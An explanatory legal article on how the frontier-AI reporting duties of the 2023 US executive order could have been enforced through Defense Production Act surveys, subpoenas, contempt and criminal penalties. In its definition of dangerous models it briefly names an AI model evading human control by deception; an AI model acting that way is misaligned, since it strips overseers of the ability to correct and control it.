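# Enforcement of the frontier AI reporting duties in the 2023 US executive order

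## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report?

Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly assigned work to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines, assessing risks and recruiting specialists. Section 4.2(a) also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training runs, security and safety test results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to disclose it as well. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A Commerce rule that would have made the reports quarterly never took effect.

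### How an order reaches a company

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it as far as the law allows, and a later president can withdraw it with a signature. It cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything. The president needs separate legal authority to do that, which in practice means a statute passed by Congress.

Section 4.2(a) is addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the Federal Register's text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), within 90 days the Secretary "shall require" companies to report, "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". Developers therefore had nothing to report until Commerce required it, and the legal force of that requirement would depend on the Act. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, classes the order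 as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. That is right for the order as a whole, but section 4.2(a) applies to the government only in form, since it directs Commerce to make companies report.

Biden's 2023 order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud-computing providers to report foreign customers who train large models. For these rules, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

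### The statute and the agency

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Only three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts for national defense and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production needed for national defense. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including a power to obtain information from businesses.

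Biden cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which carried out his instruction, cited section 705, the information-gathering power in Title VII. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys American industry. A 2012 executive order delegated the president's survey power to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS. These industrial base surveys are questionnaires, and BIS notes on its survey page that the organizations it identifies must answer them. Most cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, often at the request of the Defense Department or another agency with a supplier problem. AI safety tests were a new subject for these surveys.

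Most of the DPA's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and section 705 is not among the four exceptions the Congressional Research Service lists. The powers did not lapse while Biden's order was in force, because the renewal then in effect ran to 30 September 2025. They lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, after the order had ended. By August 2026 the expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the DPA in its August draft of a stopgap funding act, and Trump signed the finished act on 2 September. The White House's signing notice, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), mentions extensions for a broad range of programs but does not name the DPA. The DPA has therefore probably been extended past 30 September.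 If its extension matches those of the neighboring programs in the draft, it runs only to 11 December 2026.

### What the reports had to contain

The order required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could be dangerous. A company could therefore have to report before it had trained anything. Companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis", so a single filing would not have been enough.

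A company had to describe any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, and the physical and digital measures that protected the training process from tampering by sophisticated attackers.

The company also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. Weights are the numerical parameters inside a trained model that determine its outputs, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

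The most important requirement for safety concerned red-team testing, a structured search for flaws or dangerous abilities in an AI system, often by people acting as attackers. Companies had to report their models' results in tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, and describe what they had done to improve those results. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write the guidance. Until the guidance was ready, the order specified that companies had to report any tests they had run of a model's ability to make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use; to discover software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them; to use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and to replicate or spread itself.

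Until NIST's guidance arrived, the order's interim wording on test results covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report, and nothing in section 4.2(a) required it to run such a test.

A separate clause on hardware covered more people. Companies, individuals and any other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This would have included a data-center operator that had never trained a model of its own.

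### Which models and clusters counted

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contained at least tens of billions of parameters and could be applied across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, high performance at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities; and evading human control by deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if safeguards kept it from displaying them to ordinary users.

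This kind of definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, because nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. In practice, the order used the amount of computation, which a company can plan in advance. Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until it did, it had to enforce the reporting duty for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one datacenter, with the machines connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition distinguishes machines that can work together on one training run from unrelated servers in the same building.

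A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that make a training run reportable. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a training run of that size would take such a cluster some weeks.

Computation is only a proxy for danger, so the interim test would cover a harmless model above the threshold but miss a dangerous one below it that was not trained on biological data.

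In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have changed these conditions. The proposed conditions, in the right-hand column, never took effect, so the interim conditions applied under the order.

| | Order's interim conditions (October 2023) | BIS's proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
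| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, without sparsity (no credit for shortcuts that skip zeros) |
| Network of a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single datacenter | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-datacenter condition |

Computers that train AI models mostly multiply two numbers and add a third. Under the draft, BIS would have counted each such step as two operations. Counting each step as one operation would in effect have doubled the model threshold.

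Very few companies were near these thresholds. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. BIS added that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, citing a tracker of large models by the research group Epoch, so there may well have been no company over that threshold. The estimate is an uncertain guide to how many companies had to report, because it counts only those already over a threshold, while the order also covered those that intended to cross one. BIS put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for fifteen companies, a trivial burden for firms that could afford such clusters.

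### From order to revocation

The order was in force for a little under fifteen months, and four dates mark its course.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order, which gives Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies that it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The deadline was two days away.
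- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes its proposed rule and invites comments until 11 October.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office. The instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of earlier orders.

BIS used an existing power to require answers to the survey. Its proposed rule would have made the survey routine, as the order's phrase "on an ongoing basis" seemed to require. The rule would have added section 702.7 to Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that governs industrial base surveys.

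Under that draft, a company planning a training run above 10^26 operations would have emailed BIS on the next quarterly date, such as 15 April, listing all the reportable activities it planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to resubmit answers that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. Once its reportable activity ended, the company would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

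The draft also covered more subjects than the order. BIS listed four that it said section 4.2(a) required companies to cover. Three of them (training, weights and red-team results) are in the order, but BIS added the fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of these models or to national-security risks. The draft would also have let BIS ask about subjects beyond these four.

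None of this became law, because BIS had not issued the proposed rule in final form when Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code, shows Part 702 ending at section 702.6 as of 20 July 2026, with no section 702.7. Part 702 still contains the general survey rules, including a section on the consequences of failure to comply. Executive Order 14409 of 2026, a newer directive on advanced AI, has some tasks in common with Biden's order, but the research service describes the newer order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary.

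While the reporting duty was in force, Commerce could have used only the powers in the DPA to compel or punish a developer that ignored the BIS survey it received in January 2024 or answered it falsely. A developer that answered truthfully would have met its whole duty under section 4.2(a), even if its red-team results showed that its new model gave novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Section 4.2(a) contains no approval step and no instruction to stop, so any power to keep the model off the market would have had to come from elsewhere.

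## What power did Commerce have to demand the information?

Commerce relied on section 705 of the DPA, which gave the president a general power to question businesses. Biden's order used only a small part of that power. The limits on the power mostly concern why officials want the information and who in the government may ask for it.

### What section 705(a) covers

The text appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Subsection (a) authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation binds everyone who fits its description, as BIS's proposed rule would have done, while a subpoena is directed at a particular person. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena on its own, but only a court can compel the recipient to obey it. The words "or otherwise" leave room for less formal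 methods, such as questionnaires, so Commerce could survey AI developers in January 2024 without first writing a regulation or issuing a subpoena.

The president may also require reports and record-keeping. A subpoena for documents normally covers papers that already exist, while a reporting requirement makes a company write a new one. Biden's order relied on the reporting power because it required companies to describe plans and security measures that they might never have set down in one place. BIS could have used the record-keeping power to make developers preserve the logs of their red-team tests, so that officials could later check a report against them, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required this.

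Section 705 allows inspection of books, records and other writings, and of premises and property, so BIS could have sent someone to a data center to check that a computing cluster was where its owner had reported it. The section would not have let officials take the servers away. It is less clear whether BIS could have demanded a copy of a model's weights. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, so the section could be read literally to cover them, but neither the order nor BIS's draft required companies to hand them over.

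Sworn testimony might have been the most useful of these tools for AI safety. Section 705 covers information, so BIS could not have used it to make a developer test its model for dangerous abilities. But BIS could have asked the company's researchers to testify under oath about what they had seen the model do and why nobody had tested it for those abilities. Anyone under subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to make a record of their own testimony. A company can keep its original documents where it normally stores them if it supplies a copy certified under oath.

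The power applies to "any person". The DPA defines a person to include individuals, corporations and any other organized group, and BIS also counts universities and non-profit organizations. A developer did not need a government contract to be covered.

### The purpose of a demand

Officials can ask only for what is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA. Congress left that judgment to the president, but the DPA is about industrial supply for national defense. This wording alone is a poor fit for a questionnaire about whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen.

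In December 2003, Congress added a sentence that made the fit easier by confirming that officials may use the power to gather information for industry studies, which assess how well American companies could support national defense. Commerce had been running compulsory surveys for such studies since the mid-1980s, and BIS describes the amendment as clarifying an existing power. After 2003, a BIS survey had to be part of a study of an industry's capacity to support national defense, but it did not have to be connected with another DPA program, such as a priority contract for steel.

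In its 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS argued that the government needed this information for national defense. Manufacturers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It also needed safety information, because an unreliable model in a defense product could injure people, and security information, because it could not rely on a model that an enemy could manipulate.

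Reports on dangerous capabilities were the hardest to justify. BIS reasoned that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use these models to develop weapons, so the government needed to know whether to invest in defenses against them. The DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security, which supports this reasoning. But the link between a red-team test for biological weapons and the capabilities of American industry is indirect, and a developer could have challenged it in court.

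### Conditions before a demand

Congress also directed the president to issue regulations restricting when officials can use the power. Before they use it, a "competent authority" must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency can supply adequate and authoritative data.

BIS put these conditions into Part 702, which it issued as a final rule in the Federal Register (2015). Before it sends a survey, BIS must establish the scope and purpose, confirm that they are consistent with its DPA powers, and check for duplication. BIS's own staff make these decisions without outside approval. BIS also narrowed the duplication test, which under the statute covers data available from another agency, to data available to BIS. It can therefore ask a company for information that another agency already holds, if BIS cannot get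 it from that agency. A developer that had shared its test results with an intelligence agency could still have had to send them to BIS.

A separate statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act, provides the outside check on BIS surveys. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews them before they go out, and the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a survey that lacks a valid control number from that office. For the quarterly AI reports, BIS planned to use its existing number, 0694-0119, which covers assessments of critical industrial sectors and technologies generally.

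### From the president to BIS

The president's survey power passed to Commerce, and then to BIS, through President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012. BIS cites section 104 of that order as the basis for its industry studies, and section 802 for its power to decide whether survey answers stay confidential.

The delegation of the subpoena power is less clear. Section 802(b) of Obama's order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, gives agencies that power for parts II and III of the order, its section 702, and the Treasury's review of foreign investments. Part II deals with priority contracts and part III with financial incentives for production. Section 702 of the order, which is unrelated to Part 702 of the regulations, deals with offsets, the side benefits that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. Industry studies are in part I, which section 802(b) does not list. Yet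 BIS's regulations allow it to subpoena a company that fails to answer a survey.

Commerce had the power to send AI developers a questionnaire and require them to answer it. The list concerns only subpoenas, and the general delegation in section 802(a) covers the president's Title VII powers except those named in section 802(c). Those exceptions include foreign-investment review and the power to fix certain salaries, but not section 705.

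Commerce's subpoena power has a gap on paper, though it would probably not have defeated a subpoena. Obama's order introduces its list of programs with "shall include", which usually means that a list is incomplete. BIS relied on the same reasoning when it read the word "includes" in the DPA's definition of a person to cover federal agencies. The opposing argument is also respectable: if agencies already had subpoena power for every DPA program, Obama had no reason to name particular ones. Biden could have settled the matter in his own order, but section 4.2(a) does not mention subpoenas. A developer could have raised this point to resist a subpoena, but it would have helped less against a prosecution for willfully ignoring the survey, because that offense does not require a subpoena.

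### How a survey works

BIS and the agency that requests a study together choose who receives the survey. They look for people likely to have relevant information, however remote their connection with the industry. A supplier of raw materials several transactions away from the finished product can receive one. BIS could therefore have surveyed chip suppliers and cloud providers about AI, as well as the developers it surveyed in January 2024.

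Section 702.4 requires every survey recipient to return a "complete and adequate response" by the deadline in the accompanying letter. An answer is inadequate if it does not address the question or gives totals where BIS wanted specifics. A developer that gave one overall safety score when asked about individual biological tests would probably have failed this standard. Surveys also typically have a section in which an authorized official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

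BIS may excuse a recipient that:

- has no physical presence of any kind in the United States
- has no direct or indirect association with the subject of the survey
- ceased business more than 12 months before receiving it
- has been in business for less than a year
- would find it impractical or unduly time-consuming to answer

BIS decides whether to grant these exemptions. The one for new businesses makes sense for a small machine shop, but a well-funded AI laboratory could in principle plan a very large training run in its first year, and BIS would not have had to excuse it.

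A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from answering, because the legal duty to answer overrides private contracts. A developer could not have withheld test results because it had promised secrecy to the contractor that ran the tests. BIS treats the answers as confidential. A company can ask for more time, generally up to two weeks, and can ask again, but the original deadline applies until BIS grants the request. BIS can return an incomplete answer and set a new date for the rest.

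In 2015 BIS described these surveys as "one-time exercises". A single survey suits a study of the titanium industry, for example, but AI developers train new models continually. BIS could have sent them a new survey every few months, but it proposed a fixed reporting schedule instead.

### The schedule that BIS proposed

The proposed notification dates were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each notice would have covered the following six months. A company that had planned by 15 April to start a reportable training run on 1 September would have listed the run that day and again on 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions on 15 April, the company would have had 30 days to answer, until 15 May. If BIS had found the answers incomplete that day, the company would have had 14 days to correct them, until 29 May, and seven more for clarification, until 5 June, nearly three months before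 the run began.

The draft set no deadlines for BIS, so a real exchange could have taken much longer. BIS could also have sent an incomplete answer back every 14 days until it was satisfied. Companies that had fully answered the January 2024 survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

The draft was weaker on runs planned at short notice. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that companies would report activities from the quarter as well as those planned for the next six months, but the proposed regulation itself required them to identify only planned activities. A company that decided on 20 April to train a model and finished by 10 July would have had nothing to list on 15 April. It would still have had to notify BIS on 15 July under another paragraph, but the instruction on what to list would not have clearly covered the finished run.

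A similar mismatch affected red-team results, many of which a company can produce only after training. Under the proposed regulation, BIS would have sent its questions after a company gave notice of a reportable run or cluster. In the seven quarterly confirmations that followed, the company would have affirmed only that it had no such activity. BIS's explanation instead described the company affirming that it had no additions or changes to its last report, and a new test result for an old model would have counted as a change. Under the regulation's own wording, a company that had trained one model and planned no more might have had no scheduled occasion to report the result. BIS could have fixed this in a final rule or asked for the result in a separate survey. The largest developers would rarely have benefited from the omission, since they would probably have had another run to report.

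The draft would also have covered fewer foreign companies than the survey power does. It applied to entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and to individuals who were American citizens, permanent residents or present in the country. A foreign corporation with an American office but no American subsidiary could receive an ordinary BIS survey, but would not itself have been subject to the quarterly reporting duty.

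### What the power depends on

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he withdrew the instruction to collect reports on AI, but Section 705, Obama's delegation and Part 702 remained in force. BIS still runs surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. BIS could in principle survey AI developers again without a new executive order if it could define a suitable defense purpose.

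The duty to answer the 2024 survey did not end retroactively. Under section 706 of the Defense Production Act, ending an order issued under the act does not defeat a suit or prosecution over an earlier violation.

The power depends on Congress renewing the DPA, which it has recently done for a few months at a time. In November 2025 it extended the DPA to 30 January 2026, and in December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of its draft of the stopgap funding act, sets the expiry date at 11 December 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities that the signed act extended. The DPA therefore almost certainly now expires on 11 December 2026.

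Members of Congress have proposed longer extensions. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. Representative French Hill of Arkansas also offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that would move the expiry to 2031 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not agreed on that defense bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

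If Congress lets the DPA lapse on 11 December, BIS may not lose its information power at once. Section 705(a) lets the president use the power while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would run to December 2028. However, section 705 would itself expire, because Congress left it off the short list of exceptions. Read strictly, an expired section cannot grant a power, but that reading would make the two-year phrase meaningless, a result courts generally try to avoid. More plausibly, the power outlives the rest of the DPA so that officials can finish their investigations. BIS would then have a good case for pursuing a company that had not answered a survey sent before the lapse, and a weaker one for starting a new study of AI developers.

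## What could happen to a developer that refused or misreported?

Only a federal court could have fined or otherwise punished a developer for ignoring BIS's January 2024 survey. BIS can penalize exporters itself under its export-control powers, but the DPA gives it no similar power. Section 702.5 of BIS's regulations provides for a civil process, which starts with a subpoena, and for criminal prosecution. Section 706 of the DPA also lets the government ask a judge for an order without first serving a subpoena, an option the regulations leave out.

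The Justice Department would have controlled any court case against a developer, because section 706(b) of the Defense Production Act gives the Attorney General supervision and control over all litigation under the act. The Bureau of Industry and Security could send a survey and a subpoena, but it needed Justice Department lawyers to go to court.

### From an unanswered survey to a court order

A developer that had sent nothing by the deadline would have been in breach of section 702.4. A developer that had sent vague answers would also have been in breach, because BIS treats an inadequate response as noncompliance. Neither would have owed any money at that point. BIS would probably have returned the vague answers with a new deadline and reminded the developer that had sent nothing that it had to reply.

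If that had failed, BIS could have issued a subpoena for the same information. Section 702.5 provides that it "may" do so, so it could also have let the matter drop. Ignoring the subpoena would have had no immediate consequences for the developer, because BIS cannot enforce one.

The Justice Department could then have applied to a federal district court in any district where the developer resided or did business. A company that sells software across the country does business almost everywhere, so the government would have had a wide choice of courts. The developer could have raised its legal objections in court. A judge who rejected them would then have ordered the developer to comply by a certain date.

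The DPA and BIS's regulations differ slightly on what such an order can contain. Section 705(a) lets the court order a person to testify or to produce documents, while BIS's regulations describe an order "that would compel the person to submit the completed survey". A developer could have argued that a court cannot order it to produce a completed survey, because that document does not exist until the company writes it. The argument would probably only have delayed enforcement, since the government could have subpoenaed existing test reports and training plans, questioned the company's staff under oath, or asked for a compliance order under section 706.

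Up to this point the developer would have paid only its lawyers. Even if it had won, section 706(b) would have barred it from recovering its court costs from the government. It might also have worried about its standing with the government as an important customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells recipients of another mandatory survey that individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding. That promise covers a company's answers, so a company that sent none could not have relied on it.

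### Contempt of court

If a company disobeys a court order, section 705(a) lets the court punish it for contempt. The DPA caps the fine for a criminal conviction for willful failure to comply at $10,000, but Congress set no dollar limit for contempt, which makes it the strongest pressure available against a rich company.

A judge can use civil contempt to make someone obey, by setting a daily fine or jailing a person who refuses to testify, and the sanction ends when they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and a defendant facing a heavy penalty has a right to a jury. The government would have wanted answers from an AI developer, so it would have asked for civil contempt first.

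In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges setting coercive fines to consider the harm that continued disobedience would do, the likely effect of the fine and the defendant's resources. It would therefore take a larger fine to make a large AI laboratory comply than a machine shop. The government would also have had to explain how each day without the completed questionnaire harmed the country.

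A 2023 dispute between Twitter and federal prosecutors gives an idea of the possible fines. The prosecutors had a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, but Twitter wanted the court to rule on its objection to a secrecy order before handing anything over. According to Reader Supported News, in *Twitter Was Fined $350,000 for Failing to Turn Over Trump's Data*, Judge Beryl Howell set a fine of $50,000 a day that doubled every day, and Twitter produced the records three days later. It had to pay $350,000 ($50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2023), upheld the fine.

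A fine that starts at $50,000 and doubles daily totals $50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) after *n* days. Twitter would have owed $6.35 million after a week and about $819 million after two, though an appeals court would probably have stopped the fine from growing that large.

Twitter's case is only loosely comparable to an AI survey because Twitter was resisting a search warrant in a criminal investigation. A judge might have thought an industry study could wait, so a flat daily fine would have been more likely. One part of the ruling is more relevant. The appeals court rejected Twitter's argument that the judge should have delayed enforcement until she had resolved its other objection. A developer that disputed, say, how BIS would store its answers could not have assumed that the fines would wait until that dispute ended.

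If BIS had subpoenaed a researcher or executive to testify, that person could have gone to jail for refusing. An employee facing jail would probably have been more willing to cooperate than the company.

### The shortcut in section 706

Under section 706(a), the government can go to court when the president judges that someone has violated the DPA or is about to. The judge can forbid the violation or order the person to comply. If a developer had announced in early February 2024 that it would not answer the survey, the Justice Department could have sought a court order before the deadline, without BIS needing a subpoena. Disobeying that order would also have been contempt.

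The developer might have made the weak argument that section 706(a) covers only violations of a "provision" of the DPA, while the duty to answer a survey is in BIS's regulations. But section 705(c) of the DPA itself makes it an offense to willfully break a rule issued under section 705, and section 706(b) gives district courts jurisdiction over breaches of any rule or order under the act.

Under section 706(a), an order "shall be granted" once the government has shown a violation, but a judge could probably still refuse one. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that almost identical words in a wartime price-control statute left judges the discretion to refuse an injunction. A developer that had answered late and promised to answer on time in future would have had a fair chance of persuading a judge that no order was necessary.

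An order under section 706 would also have been limited to the violation. Training a large model without permission was legal while Biden's order was in force, so a judge enforcing the survey could have ordered the company to describe its training run but would have had no evident basis for stopping the run.

### Criminal prosecution for refusing

Under section 705(c), anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705, or a rule or order under it, requires can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Prosecutors could have brought charges without waiting for the civil route to finish or for BIS to issue a subpoena, but a conviction would not have given BIS the information it had asked for.

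The DPA does not define "willfully." In criminal law it usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke, as the Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). A company that lost the survey in a spam folder, or misread a question, would not have been guilty. A company that had opened the survey would have found it hard to claim that it didn't know it had to comply, because the cover page typically states the legal requirement, according to a 2015 BIS notice in the Federal Register. A subpoena and reminders would have further strengthened the prosecution's case.

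A developer that refused openly because its lawyers had advised that the demand was unlawful would have been hard to convict. If it sincerely believed that it had no duty to answer, a jury might well have found that it had not acted willfully. Prosecutors would probably have preferred to settle the legal question in a civil case, where they did not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

Prosecutors could have charged companies or individuals under Section 705(c). The survey was addressed to the company, so to charge an individual they would have had to show that this person knowingly caused the failure to comply. An executive who decided not to answer would have been much more likely to meet that test than an engineer whose test results were never reported. An officer who did not know about the survey would not have been liable, whatever their rank.

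Prosecutors have charged individuals under the DPA for conduct through a company. In *Norfolk Man Charged with Price Gouging N95 Masks* (2023), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced a charge against Jason Colantuoni, alleging that he conspired to sell overpriced masks to hospitals through a company a friend had formed. He agreed to plead guilty. The charge fell under Title I, which bans hoarding and price gouging of scarce materials, and price gouging is much easier to explain to a jury than a failure to answer a survey.

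### The real maximum fine

The $10,000 maximum fine in section 705(c) is out of date. A general statute on federal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets higher maximums for most federal crimes based on the class of the offense, and a court can use whichever maximum is greatest. The law firm Burnham & Gorokhov explains in *A Novel Criminal Offense for the Novel Coronavirus* that the DPA's Title I offense is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious type, because its maximum prison term is one year. Section 705(c) has the same maximum term, so its offense is in the same class.

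For a Class A misdemeanor that causes no death, section 3571, the general federal fine statute, allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. A law can keep its own lower limit only by specifically exempting the offense from section 3571, and section 705(c) contains no such exemption. Section 3571 already allowed much larger fines in 1992, when Congress raised the fine in section 705 from $1,000 to $10,000 without adding an exemption.

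Federal prosecutors have been inconsistent about the maximum fine. The Massachusetts office gave Colantuoni's maximum as $10,000. In *Bergen County Company Admits Price Gouging KN95 Masks During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, gave a company's maximum for a DPA violation as $200,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that was greater. Section 3571 supports the New Jersey office's figure, and the Massachusetts office probably copied its figure from the DPA.

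| Offense | Individual | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Willful refusal, section 705(c) read alone | $10,000 and one year in prison | $10,000 |
| Willful refusal, with section 3571 | $100,000 and one year | $200,000 |
| False statement, with section 3571 | $250,000 and five years | $500,000 |

The alternative fine of twice the gain can be much larger in a price-gouging case. The New Jersey company TSC Agency and a partner sold 100,000 masks at $5.25 each, more than 400 percent above TSC's acquisition cost. Before other expenses, they must have made at least $4.20 on each mask, or $420,000, and twice that is $840,000.

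A developer that ignored a survey would have gained very little. By BIS's estimate for the quarterly reports, it would have avoided about 330 hours of work a year. Even if that work cost $300 an hour and a court counted the saving as a gain, a fine of twice the gain would be $198,000, slightly less than the ordinary maximum. Prosecutors might have tried to count revenue from a model whose dangers the company had concealed. But Biden's order required no approval before release, so the company could have reported the danger and sold the model anyway. A court can also refuse to calculate the gain if doing so would unduly complicate sentencing.

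Prosecutors could have brought more than one charge, for example one for the survey and another for the subpoena. Under BIS's proposed quarterly rule, which never took effect, a company that willfully missed four notices in a year might have faced four charges and fines of up to $800,000 in total. The proposed rule had no penalty clause, but section 705(c) covers any rule issued under section 705.

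An executive who ordered a refusal could have been fined up to $100,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. Under 18 U.S.C. 3572(f), a company may not pay a fine imposed on its director, officer or employee unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it, so the executive could have had to pay personally.

Most such cases would probably have ended in a negotiated settlement. *Two Ocean County Companies Agree to Resolve Price-Gouging Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2020) describes one. Two importers accused of violating the DPA signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets agreed conditions. One importer agreed to give up $400,000 in profits to compensate its customers. Both agreed to sell about 11 million seized items at cost and to send the government written reports on the sales twice a year.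 With an AI developer, prosecutors could have asked for answers to the survey and regular reports afterwards, which is what Biden's order was meant to obtain.

### False answers

Lying to BIS would have been a more serious crime than refusing to answer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a felony to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. The maximum prison term is normally five years. Section 3571 sets the maximum fine at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or again, alternatively, twice the gain or loss. A statement is material if it could have influenced the agency, so a lie could have been a crime even if BIS had not believed it.

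The official who certified the company's answers would have been the obvious person to charge if that official knew an answer was false. An official deceived by the engineers would have certified the answers in good faith, and the engineers would have risked charges instead.

Some false answers would have been much easier to prove than others. If a company had told BIS that a planned run would use 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, when its own budget provided for 2 × 10^26, the budget would have been enough to convict it. An internal report would have been similar evidence against a company that recorded several successes in a test of biological-weapons assistance but told BIS there were none. But if the company had reported the results correctly and added that it considered the risk low, prosecutors would have had to prove that it did not believe this.

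A developer could also have answered selectively. If it had listed ten tests but left out the two with bad results, its response would have been incomplete, and BIS could have returned it or treated it as a breach of section 702.4. If the company had also certified the list as complete, knowing that it was not, it would have made a false statement. Destroying the logs of those two tests to keep them from BIS could have carried a heavier penalty, because 18 U.S.C. 1519 allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a matter before a federal agency.

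For a developer with something to hide, an open refusal was thus legally safer than a lie. But BIS would have noticed a missing survey immediately, while it might never have discovered a false one unless it inspected the company's records, questioned its staff or heard from a whistleblower.

### The developer that ran no tests

Biden's order covered only tests that a company had "conducted", so a developer that had run no tests for dangerous capabilities could have answered "none" without committing an offense. Section 705(c) punishes only a failure to do something the law requires, and section 1001 would not have applied because the answer would have been true.

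On paper, this gave developers a reason not to test their models. A company that found its model helped novices with pathogens had to report the finding or risk prosecution, but it had nothing to report if it only suspected this and chose not to test. The incentive was probably weak in practice, since a company that reported the finding could still have released the model. Developers also have other reasons to test, including their customers and their liability if something goes wrong.

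It was not always clear whether a company had done any tests. BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws. If three employees had spent an afternoon asking a model about toxins and one of them had written an alarmed email, the company could have argued that this was not structured testing. It could also have argued that it had not "conducted" tests run by an outside evaluator. Both arguments seem evasive to me, but unclear wording helps a defendant charged with acting willfully.

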